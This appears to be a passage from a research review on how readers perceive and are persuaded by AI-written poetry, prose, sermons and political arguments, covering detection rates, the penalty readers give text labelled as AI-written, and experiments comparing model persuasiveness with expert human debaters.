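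Readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a person or the model 45.8 per cent of the time. They scored 51.4 per cent on the nonsense verse, which is close to chance, and 40.2 per cent on the modern poems, which is below it. The ratings help explain the lower score. Readers thought the model's modern stanzas made more sense than the poets' (2.49 against 1.61 on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes") and were more serious (2.50 against 1.63). One of the originals, Marie Iljašenko's *The Jellyfish Museum*, is an unrhymed poem in which two old acquaintances meet among tanks of glowing jellyfish, and it hints at a war memorial outside. The model's continuation rhymes and resembles conventional love poetry, with time stopping as two people look into each other's eyes. A reader who sees only one stanza will probably find the model's easier to follow.

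Readers also liked the AI stanzas better, rating them 2.0 on average against 1.4 for the poets' stanzas. They were not enthusiastic about either, since the averages imply a scale from 0 to 4, on which 2 means "I can't decide". The readers were mostly students and the researchers' friends and acquaintances, and only a few had professional experience with poetry. Judging single stanzas may also favour the model, since a poet's stanza can depend on lines the reader has not seen. On the other hand, Marklová and colleagues used a simple request and did not select or edit the results, because they wanted to test the kind of text likely to flood the internet. They think more effort would have produced much better poems.

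*Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) compared AI poems with the work of 11 little-known poets who mostly publish online. Three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, wrote the AI poems after seeing two examples of a poet's work. Sixteen people who knew something about English poetry and AI writing made 320 judgments, of which 44.7 per cent were correct. They mistook 54 per cent of the AI poems for human work and 57.5 per cent of the human poems for AI work.

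This study is weaker evidence than the Czech one. Two people judging the same poem agreed only 36 per cent of the time. Biswas and colleagues concede that they should have surveyed native English speakers and asked for an overall verdict as well as ratings of how AI-like a poem seemed in its clarity, originality and three other respects. The accuracy figure presumably depends on how they turned those ratings into guesses. More interestingly, another model, Gemma 4, classified 90 per cent of the whole collection correctly without any training on it. The most common reason in its output for identifying a poem as AI-written was a rigid and predictable rhyme scheme, which is roughly Davis's rule.

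So the poems contain clues that readers miss or misinterpret. Readers might learn to use these clues with practice, but a model can also learn to avoid them. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) ran a seven-month poetry workshop in Hebrew for GPT-4, without retraining it. In each session they explained a principle, asked for drafts, criticised them and asked for revisions, and the model summarised the principle for later use. It learned to write coherent free verse but never managed consistent rhyme and metre. It chose a pen name, Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher brought out a collection of the poems.

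Tohar and colleagues then gave 50 humanities students and graduates three poems by the model and three by established poets. The readers called 52 per cent of the AI poems human and 54 per cent of the human poems human. They knew more about literature than Porter and Machery's readers, but were still right only about half the time. With only 300 judgments, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −14 to 18 percentage points, so the readers may still have had a moderate ability to tell the poems apart. The researchers selected the 18 AI poems from 30 the model wrote, to reduce near-duplicates and cover more topics. They did not ask readers how much they liked the poems.

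### Expert and lay readers

Expert readers can tell model-written poems from human ones more often than other readers can, and they rate them lower. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set contained a human poem, a poem GPT-5.2 wrote without guidance, and one it wrote with guidance on form. First place earned two points and second place one, so a judge who ranked at random would give each kind about 40 points. The human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge, the guided poems 45.0 and the unguided ones 26.2. The gap between the human and guided poems was within chance, but with only five judges, who agreed only modestly with one another, the study can't establish that the two are equal.

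*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest comparison of expert and lay readers, and it used prose. The study recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of them studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online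 research platform served as general readers.

When the models had only the instructions, general readers chose the AI passage 50 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human one. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study with the same expert writers, experts chose the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases.

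The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, with a separate version for each author. They left out the passages that the writers were imitating. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, and they now chose the AI passage for quality about 58 per cent of the time. General readers chose it 70 per cent of the time. For faithfulness to the author's style, experts chose the AI passage 74 per cent of the time and general readers 80 per cent.

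The experts' new preference for the model's writing on quality was modest. They chose it 58 per cent of the time, and the share was 62 per cent in the companion study, although the study's odds ratio of 1.87 makes the lead sound like almost two to one. The change from strong dislike to mild preference is still striking, and it came from a fairly cheap procedure. Training a model on one author's books and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of 81 dollars, while the MFA writers would have charged about 25,000 dollars for a manuscript of that length. A person would still need to assemble and edit the raw text.

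Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the habits that experts recognise. A commercial detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages from ordinary prompting as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts liked passages less when the detector rated them as more machine-like, and cliché density explained part of this link. Lay readers did not rate texts lower for these features in either condition. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers, in their written reasons, mostly praised flow, clarity and organisation, or said a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

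General readers also disagreed widely with one another. On a scale of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means unanimity, they scored 0.08 for quality before fine-tuning and 0.12 after, while the experts scored 0.41 and 0.67. The general readers' average preference of 70 per cent is real, but they agreed so little that it would help a persuader only slightly in predicting which passage a particular reader will like.

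The human competition was also weaker than the study's title may suggest. Readers compared AI with young writers asked to imitate authors such as Han Kang and Atwood, not with those authors themselves. The passages were too short to need a sustained plot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that models of the time could not sustain one over thousands of words. The imitated authors also did not write to persuade. It would be reasonable to conclude that a fine-tuned model can match a talented graduate writer over a page.

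A much larger but less careful test points in the same direction. On 9 March 2026, The New York Times published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson, which Tures describes in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* as five paired passages. More than 86,000 readers took it, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54 per cent preferred the AI writing. With that many readers, chance can't explain the result, but a different choice of passages might have put the human writers ahead.

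### Whether readers are more moved

Porter and Machery's experiment is the main evidence that AI poems move readers more than human ones. The University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* reports that readers in the experiment found the AI poems more inspiring, meaningful, moving and profound. Models have improved at writing poems that readers rate highly. Marklová and colleagues summarise experiments with GPT-2, a model from 2019, in which readers generally rated human poems higher for both beauty and emotion.

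But "moving" was one of 14 qualities that each reader rated for each poem, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the 14 ratings were strongly related. A reader who liked a poem probably rated it highly on everything, including wit and rhythm. If so, the "moving" ratings show little more than that people liked the AI poems. Readers who rate a poem as moving are also judging the poem as much as reporting a feeling. Wassiliwizky and colleagues recorded goosebumps in people listening to poems, and a similar experiment with human and AI poems would be a far better test of whether AI poems move people.

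Porter and Machery's explanation is still a reason to take the possibility seriously. If AI poems communicate a mood or an emotion more clearly to people who rarely read poetry, they may suit a persuader better than great poems. An appeal for flood victims, for example, has to make readers pity the right people within a minute, and a poem that rewards rereading is poorly suited to that. The lay judges who preferred AI prose also sometimes mentioned its emotional impact, though they did not explain what caused it.

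Clarity probably helps more on the first poem a person reads than on the fiftieth, because a model's poems tend to repeat themselves. Davis noticed that all five imitations of Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape", and that four of the five imitations of Whitman have lines of nearly the same length. Biswas and colleagues measured this repetition across thousands of poems. The human poems used 13,574 different words out of about 105,000 in total. Llama used 5,868 out of 164,000, and even Qwen, the most varied of the three models, used only 8,480 out of 122,000. Some of this difference is to be expected, since 11 people wrote the human poems and a single system wrote each model's, but a persuader would probably also use a single system.

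Porter and Machery's readers saw ten poems each, and the Czech readers saw 16 stanzas. That is too few to show whether readers would tire of a model's verse, learn to recognise it, or become more attached to it. Plato's worry about repeated exposure depends on the last of these. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés from prose, so a persuader might also be able to avoid monotony, at least with readers who don't compare what they've read.

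## What changes when a reader knows or guesses that a machine is the author

Porter and Machery's readers preferred the AI poems when they weren't told who had written each one. People usually rate the same text lower when they know or believe a model wrote it than when they think a person did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this difference the human premium and cite studies that found it for paintings, music and news headlines as well as for writing. Researchers measure it by putting different labels on one text, so differences in quality can't explain the result.

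### The human premium

The largest set of experiments on creative writing comes from Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Between March 2023 and June 2024 they ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Each person usually read one short poem or story by ChatGPT and was told that the author was either an AI model or a person, most often "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. A text that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7.

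Raj, Berg and Seamans used most of their 16 experiments to try to change the size of the penalty for AI authorship. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, they compared poems with prose, sad texts with cheerful ones, and stories about people with stories about animals, robots and aliens. They asked some readers to judge a text as art and others its objective quality. They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. A few of these changes mattered in one experiment, but none mattered consistently. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read one of five stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. The stories lost 0.39 points on a scale of appeal when readers thought a model had written them, and the same amount when readers thought a person had written them with a model's help.

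It is less clear that the penalty affects what readers do. In one of the 16 experiments, people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece of writing, and the label had no detectable effect on their choice. Another team asked ChatGPT for a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and tested it on more than 650 people. The researchers report in Stuff (2025), a South African technology site, that people said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on the story when it carried an AI label.

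Researchers have offered three main reasons for the premium, the simplest of which is effort. People often value a work more if they think it took a lot of labour, and they assume a model needs only seconds. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by the model Claude. One group saw the story credited to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", another saw it credited to Claude, and a third saw no author line. People who thought Taylor was the author guessed the story had taken 148 minutes to write, while those who thought it was Claude guessed 6 minutes (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long guesses).

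This difference in perceived effort hardly affected the ratings. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and these gaps were small enough to be due to chance. A penalty of 6.2 per cent would be only about 0.3 points here, which a study of 254 people can't reliably detect, so the result doesn't contradict the larger set of experiments. But if perceived effort strongly influenced enjoyment, cutting it from two and a half hours to six minutes should have produced an obvious drop. In all three groups, people who guessed a longer writing time did enjoy the stories more, but they may have assumed that a story they liked had taken longer to write.

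The label's effect also varied with readers' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference. Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not correctly name the stated author afterwards, although the label had appeared just above a very short text. Todasco and Cesare left them out of the analysis, but a label on a website would have no effect on readers like these.

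Raj, Berg and Seamans favour authenticity, the sense that a work honestly expresses something its maker felt or experienced, as the explanation for the label's effect. Whenever they measured it, readers found the AI-labelled text less authentic, and the label had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for this. This evidence is limited because nobody varied authenticity independently of the label, and a reader who is disappointed in a story may also call it inauthentic.

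The remaining reason is that readers want an author with a mind that can feel and intend. Readers in the 16 experiments thought that an AI author understood human feelings and experiences less well. However, when Raj, Berg and Seamans first gave people an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, the penalty did not shrink. Perhaps one article can't change such a basic belief, or perhaps people want an author who has feelings rather than one who only understands them.

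### When readers guess for themselves

Most poems that people find online have no trustworthy label, so readers have to guess whether a person or a machine wrote them, and their guesses are closely related to how much they like the work. In a study by Marklová and colleagues, Czech readers gave an average liking score of 2.3 out of 4 to stanzas they believed were written by a human and 1.0 to those they believed were written by AI. Actual authorship made less difference, with the AI-written stanzas rated higher.

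Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied this link with a much larger dataset, from a 2024 survey by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog published 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers to pick out the human-made ones and then name their favourite. Of the 11,123 people who took part, 9,152 both named a favourite and judged its origin. Of these, 76.6 per cent judged their own favourite human-made, while people who had chosen other favourites judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time.

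Chen, Zhu and Zheng adjusted for the fact that some people call nearly every picture human-made and some pictures look human-made to nearly everyone. After this adjustment, people were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite. The figure was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4). It was 22.6 among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognising famous paintings can't explain the result.

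People who disliked AI art only partly avoided it. Among those with the lowest opinion of it, 47 per cent chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60 per cent of its greatest admirers. But of those who chose one, 80 per cent of the critics and 56 per cent of the admirers thought a person had made it. These differences nearly cancel out, so in each of the five opinion groups, between 33.5 and 40.8 per cent of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed was human work. The critics were slightly better than the other groups at the test as a whole, so their mistakes weren't due to carelessness.

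The same link appears with poems. In Porter and Machery's experiment, the 230 people who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated each one and then guessed whether a person had written it. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's reanalysis, each extra point for quality on a seven-point scale went with a chance of calling the poem human that was 11.5 percentage points higher. This held equally for AI and human poems. The readers rated poems they believed human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed AI-made. Other people in the experiment were told who wrote the poems, and those told it was a named poet rated them 0.81 points higher than those told it was an AI program. Both gaps are larger than the penalty in the 16 experiments, but a poet's name adds prestige as well as a human author.

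None of this shows whether people think a person made a work because they like it, or like it because they think a person made it. A reader who cries over an unsigned poem about a dead father may conclude that only someone who had lost a father could have written it. Another may decide at the first line that a person wrote it, and read the rest more warmly. Both would rate it highly and call it human. Something in the poem, such as a sense of purpose, could also separately lead readers to like it and to think a person wrote it, or readers could give a second answer that fits their first.

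The order of the questions doesn't show whether people's guesses about authorship affected their preferences. In the picture test, people named their favourite last, so they could have chosen among the pictures they had already called human. The poetry readers rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, but the consent page had told them the study was about perceptions of authorship, so they may have been guessing as they read.

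The opinion groups provide a partial test. If believing in a human maker increases enjoyment, the link between the two should be strongest among people who care most about human art. It was 24.8 points among those with the lowest opinion of AI art and 16.6 among its greatest admirers. Since two thirds of the link remained among the admirers, Chen, Zhu and Zheng think that people may also treat their own pleasure as evidence of a human maker. Consistent with this, the few people who explained their verdict by mentioning qualities such as beauty, soul or emotion judged the work human 90 per cent of the time for poems and 80 per cent for pictures. A better test would change how much people enjoy a work while keeping the work the same. For example, researchers could play pleasant music and remind only some people that it is playing. If people treat pleasure as evidence, the link should weaken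 among those reminded.

Whatever the reason, the readers who most like an unlabelled AI poem will tend to believe that a person wrote it, so the readers it affects most are the least likely to be suspicious. A later correction may reduce their admiration, since Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which people lowered their ratings of an image after learning that AI had made it. But by then a reader may already have acted on the poem, for example by sending someone the rent money.

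### Sermons

A preacher's sincerity is especially important because preachers ask people to accept beliefs they can't check. Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), draw on the theory that people learn most readily from those who risk or give up something for what they profess. Someone who eats a mushroom shows that she thinks it's safe, and a celibate priest shows that he takes his religion seriously. A robot can recite the same doctrine but has nothing to give up for it, so the researchers expected it to inspire less commitment.

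In the first study, researchers surveyed 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, who had just heard a sermon from either a human preacher or Mindar, a robot built to look like the deity of mercy. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, for taking part and could donate any of it to the temple. In the second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned people to hear the same sermon from a robot or a person. At both temples, people found the robot, and the institution that employed it, less credible. This explained why those who had heard the robot showed less religious commitment, measured by donations and, in Singapore, also by willingness to pass on the sermon's message.

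The Singapore study is stronger, because visitors in Kyoto were not randomly assigned and heard different sermons. Mindar's sermon was a 25-minute talk with sound and light effects. Neither study had a group that heard no sermon, so we can't tell whether the robot reduced people's commitment, as the paper's title implies, or only failed to increase it as much as a human preacher did.

These robots differ from a human preacher in that a machine speaks the words, and the audience may also assume that no believer stands behind them. In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online, with no robot involved, and researchers told half of them that an advanced AI program had written it. According to Medical Xpress (2023), these readers found the sermon less credible because they thought an AI program had less capacity to think or feel like a human. So the loss of credibility doesn't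 depend on a robot's voice or body. At a church service in Fürth, Germany, in June 2023, avatars on a screen delivered words written mostly by ChatGPT. More than 300 people attended, but there was no comparison service, so their reactions are weak evidence about persuasion.

A pastor preaching a sermon that a model wrote is a different case, and probably a much more common one, since it needs no special equipment. Jackson and colleagues did not test it. Their theory suggests that such a sermon could be as persuasive as any other, because the congregation would judge it by what they know of the pastor's life. If he admitted that a model wrote it, they might judge it less favorably, as readers did with stories written with AI help in Raj, Berg and Seamans's experiments. But those readers knew nothing about the author except that he or she had taken part in an earlier study, whereas a congregation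 that has seen its pastor sit with the dying may not care who drafted his text.

### Labels on arguments

An AI label seems to weaken political arguments less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had generated the message, told another that a policy expert had written it, and told a third nothing about the author. About 92 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. After reading, average support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The study had no comparison group that read something unrelated, so this figure may overstate the effect of the messages, but the comparison between labels is sound.

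Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label. Gallegos and colleagues had chosen little-discussed policies on which people were likely to be open to persuasion, and removed factual errors from the messages. They conclude that labels would do little to protect the public, but the data are consistent with a small loss of persuasion. If the label reduced persuasion by 6 per cent, as it does ratings of stories, the loss would be 0.6 points, far too little for this study to detect. Among older participants, support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

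Other researchers have found that AI labels do weaken arguments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than the same arguments labeled as written by a human, especially a human expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a similar effect on texts correcting health misinformation, though a strong argument partly offset it.

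These results may conflict less than they seem to. Gallegos and colleagues point out that how persuasive people find a political message is a poor guide to how much it changes their minds. If so, an AI label could lower people's opinion of almost any text without reducing its influence. The apparent contrast between poems and arguments might then come from what researchers measure, since they ask people how much they like a poem but whether they agree with an argument.

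The contrast may also be real, though the explanation for it is still a hypothesis. A reader can check an argument without knowing who wrote it. For example, the money colleges earn from athletes is the same whoever cites it as a reason to pay them. But a poem about grief or a sermon about faith seems to offer the reader, in part, the author's own experience, and an AI label takes that away. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that fact-based messages are credible whatever their source, and that the penalty would probably be larger for more human-sounding appeals. Evidence from images is consistent with this. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on an AI-generated image lowered belief in the claim the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, so a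 reader who learns that AI made the image loses a reason to believe the claim.

Some evidence counts against the hypothesis that readers miss the author's experience. If they did, an AI label should hurt a text written as "I" more than the same text written as "she". Raj, Berg and Seamans tested this with both poems and stories and found no consistent difference. The label's effect also didn't depend on whether they asked people to judge a text's artistry or its objective quality. To test the idea directly, researchers could present one appeal, say for flood victims, both as a poem and as an argument, label each as human or AI-written, and measure enjoyment, attitude and donations separately. The experiments on stories, sermons and policies each used only one kind of text.

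### Arguing back

Knowing that the other party in a conversation is a machine may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Tomaino told some that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

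Tomaino's explanation is that people argue partly to win the other person over. In his pilot studies, participants thought AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they believed its position was fixed in advance or that it couldn't truly hold an opinion. They therefore saw little point in objecting, and with no objections in mind they were more open to the other side. Absorption in a story also reduces objections, though for a different reason. But few people have strong convictions about when to exercise, and someone defending a value might argue back even against a machine.

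Two other experiments on conversation did not find the same advantage for a known AI. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Dolan (2025) reports that talking to a model weakened belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts whether people thought their partner was a machine or a person. In a study of 554 people described in the review of health misinformation, talking to a model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought their partner was human. One possible reason these results differ from the earlier one is that facts matter more in a conversation about a conspiracy than in one about exercise, where a person's main defence is to keep giving her own reasons.

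Across many experiments, the effect seems to average out. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people and found AI and human communicators about equally able to change perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. AI was less effective at changing intentions. An average difference near zero could hide a disadvantage for AI where people want a sincere speaker and an advantage where they would otherwise have argued.

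## How model-written arguments change opinions

The experiments that Huang and Wang pooled had all appeared by 2023, so they tested early systems. Researchers have since run much larger experiments on arguments written by newer models. Most measure how far a person moves, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards a stance the model was told to defend, so their results are easier to compare than ratings of a poem's beauty. These experiments are the best evidence that text written by a language model changes minds, though mostly on policy questions such as taxes or smoking bans.

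### Single messages and short debates

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested messages that people read once. In late 2022 they showed 4,829 Americans either a message supporting a policy or a neutral text, such as one about the history of skiing. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the persuasive messages, and in two of the three experiments ordinary people wrote others. The models' messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. The human messages raised support by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 points for the assault weapons ban. The differences between models and people could be due to chance.

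About 94 per cent of those who read a model's message thought a person had written it. They rated this author as better informed, more logical, less angry and much less inclined to tell stories than the real human authors. The model's messages also led readers to see the policies as more compassionate, by 4.7 points, and more ethical, by 3.1 points. Human messages raised both ratings too. Moral judgments about a policy can therefore change along with support for it, even when the text reads like a briefing. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), an experiment with 4,955 people, later found that single messages from GPT-4 rivalled those of human persuasion experts.

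Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The researchers assigned each participant a side, which was not always the one they believed in.

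When GPT-4 had its opponents' personal details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between two people. In those debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without the details, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the details. Salvi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 gained from knowing its audience. That conclusion depends on comparing GPT-4 with and without the details, but their *Author Correction* (2026) reports that they miscalculated this comparison. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

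In every condition of these debates except the one where GPT-4 had personal details about its opponents, people tended to become more attached to the side they had argued for, so making a case seems to make people harder to persuade of the other side. GPT-4 did at least as well as the human opponents even though it wrote less, as its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. Its language was more analytical, while the humans told more stories and expressed more support and fellow feeling.

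### Facts and stories in conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported a much larger set of experiments in *Science* in December 2025. British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political stances that the researchers had balanced between left and right. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participants. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, although people could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

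To compare conversation with a static message, the researchers had some people read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. In conversation, a model can answer a person's own objections, but a nine-minute conversation also contains far more text than a 200-word message, so some of the gain may come from length. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interaction with a model was not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Their experiments were smaller, and a gain of three points is easy to miss without thousands of participants.

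For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to present facts and evidence, to tell stories, to point out that similar people agreed, or to argue as politicians do in Parliament. "Moral reframing" meant tying the stance to the person's own moral values, and "deep canvassing" meant drawing out the person's views and listening before arguing. The eighth set described all of these and let the model choose.

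Models told to use facts were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. No other strategy beat the simple instruction by more than 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse. Of the eight strategies, moral reframing comes closest to appealing to a person's values instead of informing her, so its poor result is mildly reassuring. However, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such strategies may fail only when a machine uses them, perhaps because people think AI has less empathy. The advantage of using facts also varies greatly between models.

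The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as statistics or statements about what another country does. This count is the conversation's claim density. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional opinion change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Larger models and models with extra training in persuasion were also more persuasive, and the training helped most where it increased the number of claims.

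Tailoring arguments to the person helped much less. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They gave the model each person's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included details such as age and politics, and trained a second model to choose among possible replies using those details. Together these methods added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and none added more than one point. The sample was large enough to establish that this gain is real, which Salvi and colleagues could not do with 900 people, but the gain is about a fifth of that from instructing the model to use facts. People seem to respond to the same arguments in much the same way, which leaves little room for tailoring to help.

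### Voters and candidates

People's opinions about a policy they have barely considered are easy to change, but their preferences between candidates in a national election should be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. People talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A further experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Each conversation lasted only three to five rounds.

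Conversations with AI models moved people's preferences by more than researchers usually find for video advertisements. According to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, conversations of about six minutes in the US moved support by nearly four points. The models moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris, depending on which candidate they argued for. Scimex's summary for journalists, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, adds that the models had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate, and that facts worked better than discussion of personality.

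Four points is a small average, and it does not show how many people changed sides. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. That might have made them wary, but people who agree to such a conversation may be unusually willing to listen. Still, as David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, told Scientific American, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that political opinions almost never change.

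### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had proven skill at persuasion and were paid to win, a harder test than matching members of the public. In three experiments on opinion, 4,055 people in Britain held 16,088 text conversations, each about one of ten policy stances. Their partner was either a person or one of several models instructed to use facts, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were not told which. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

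The human persuaders came from four groups. The weakest were a cross-section of online workers. The second group had finished in the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The fourth were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also chose the ten stances, picking those they expected to argue best. Everyone outside the first group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

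| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

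AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and its lead over every group was far larger than chance would produce. The 95 per cent interval for its lead over the debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's effect separately, since the averages might hide a few exceptional persuaders. The best was a debater at 9.9 points, still 4 points behind the AI. The AI's lead held on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. It was 5.4 points among people who were well informed about the issue and 7.0 among the less informed, which gives modest support to Gorgias's view that ignorance makes an audience easier to win over.

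AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who began by opposing their assigned stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group. Part of this gap reflects the same difference of a few points on the opinion scale. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 goes from opposing to supporting, but her support may still be weak. People with firm commitments would have to move much further.

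Human players of board games have improved after exposure to a stronger opponent, and the researchers thought the same might happen with debaters. In the second experiment, they gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, check how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After about eight hours with the tool, the debaters wrote longer messages and used more facts. They moved opinions by 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but this was only about one point better than their earlier performance, and the improvement could be due to chance. The gap between them and the AI tested alongside them narrowed from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second.

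### Why the AI won

The AI and the debaters differed most in speed and message length. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI for some people, so that its replies averaged about 55 words and arrived after a delay of about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). These conversations had as many exchanges as those with the unrestricted AI, so the number of exchanges does not explain the unrestricted AI's advantage.

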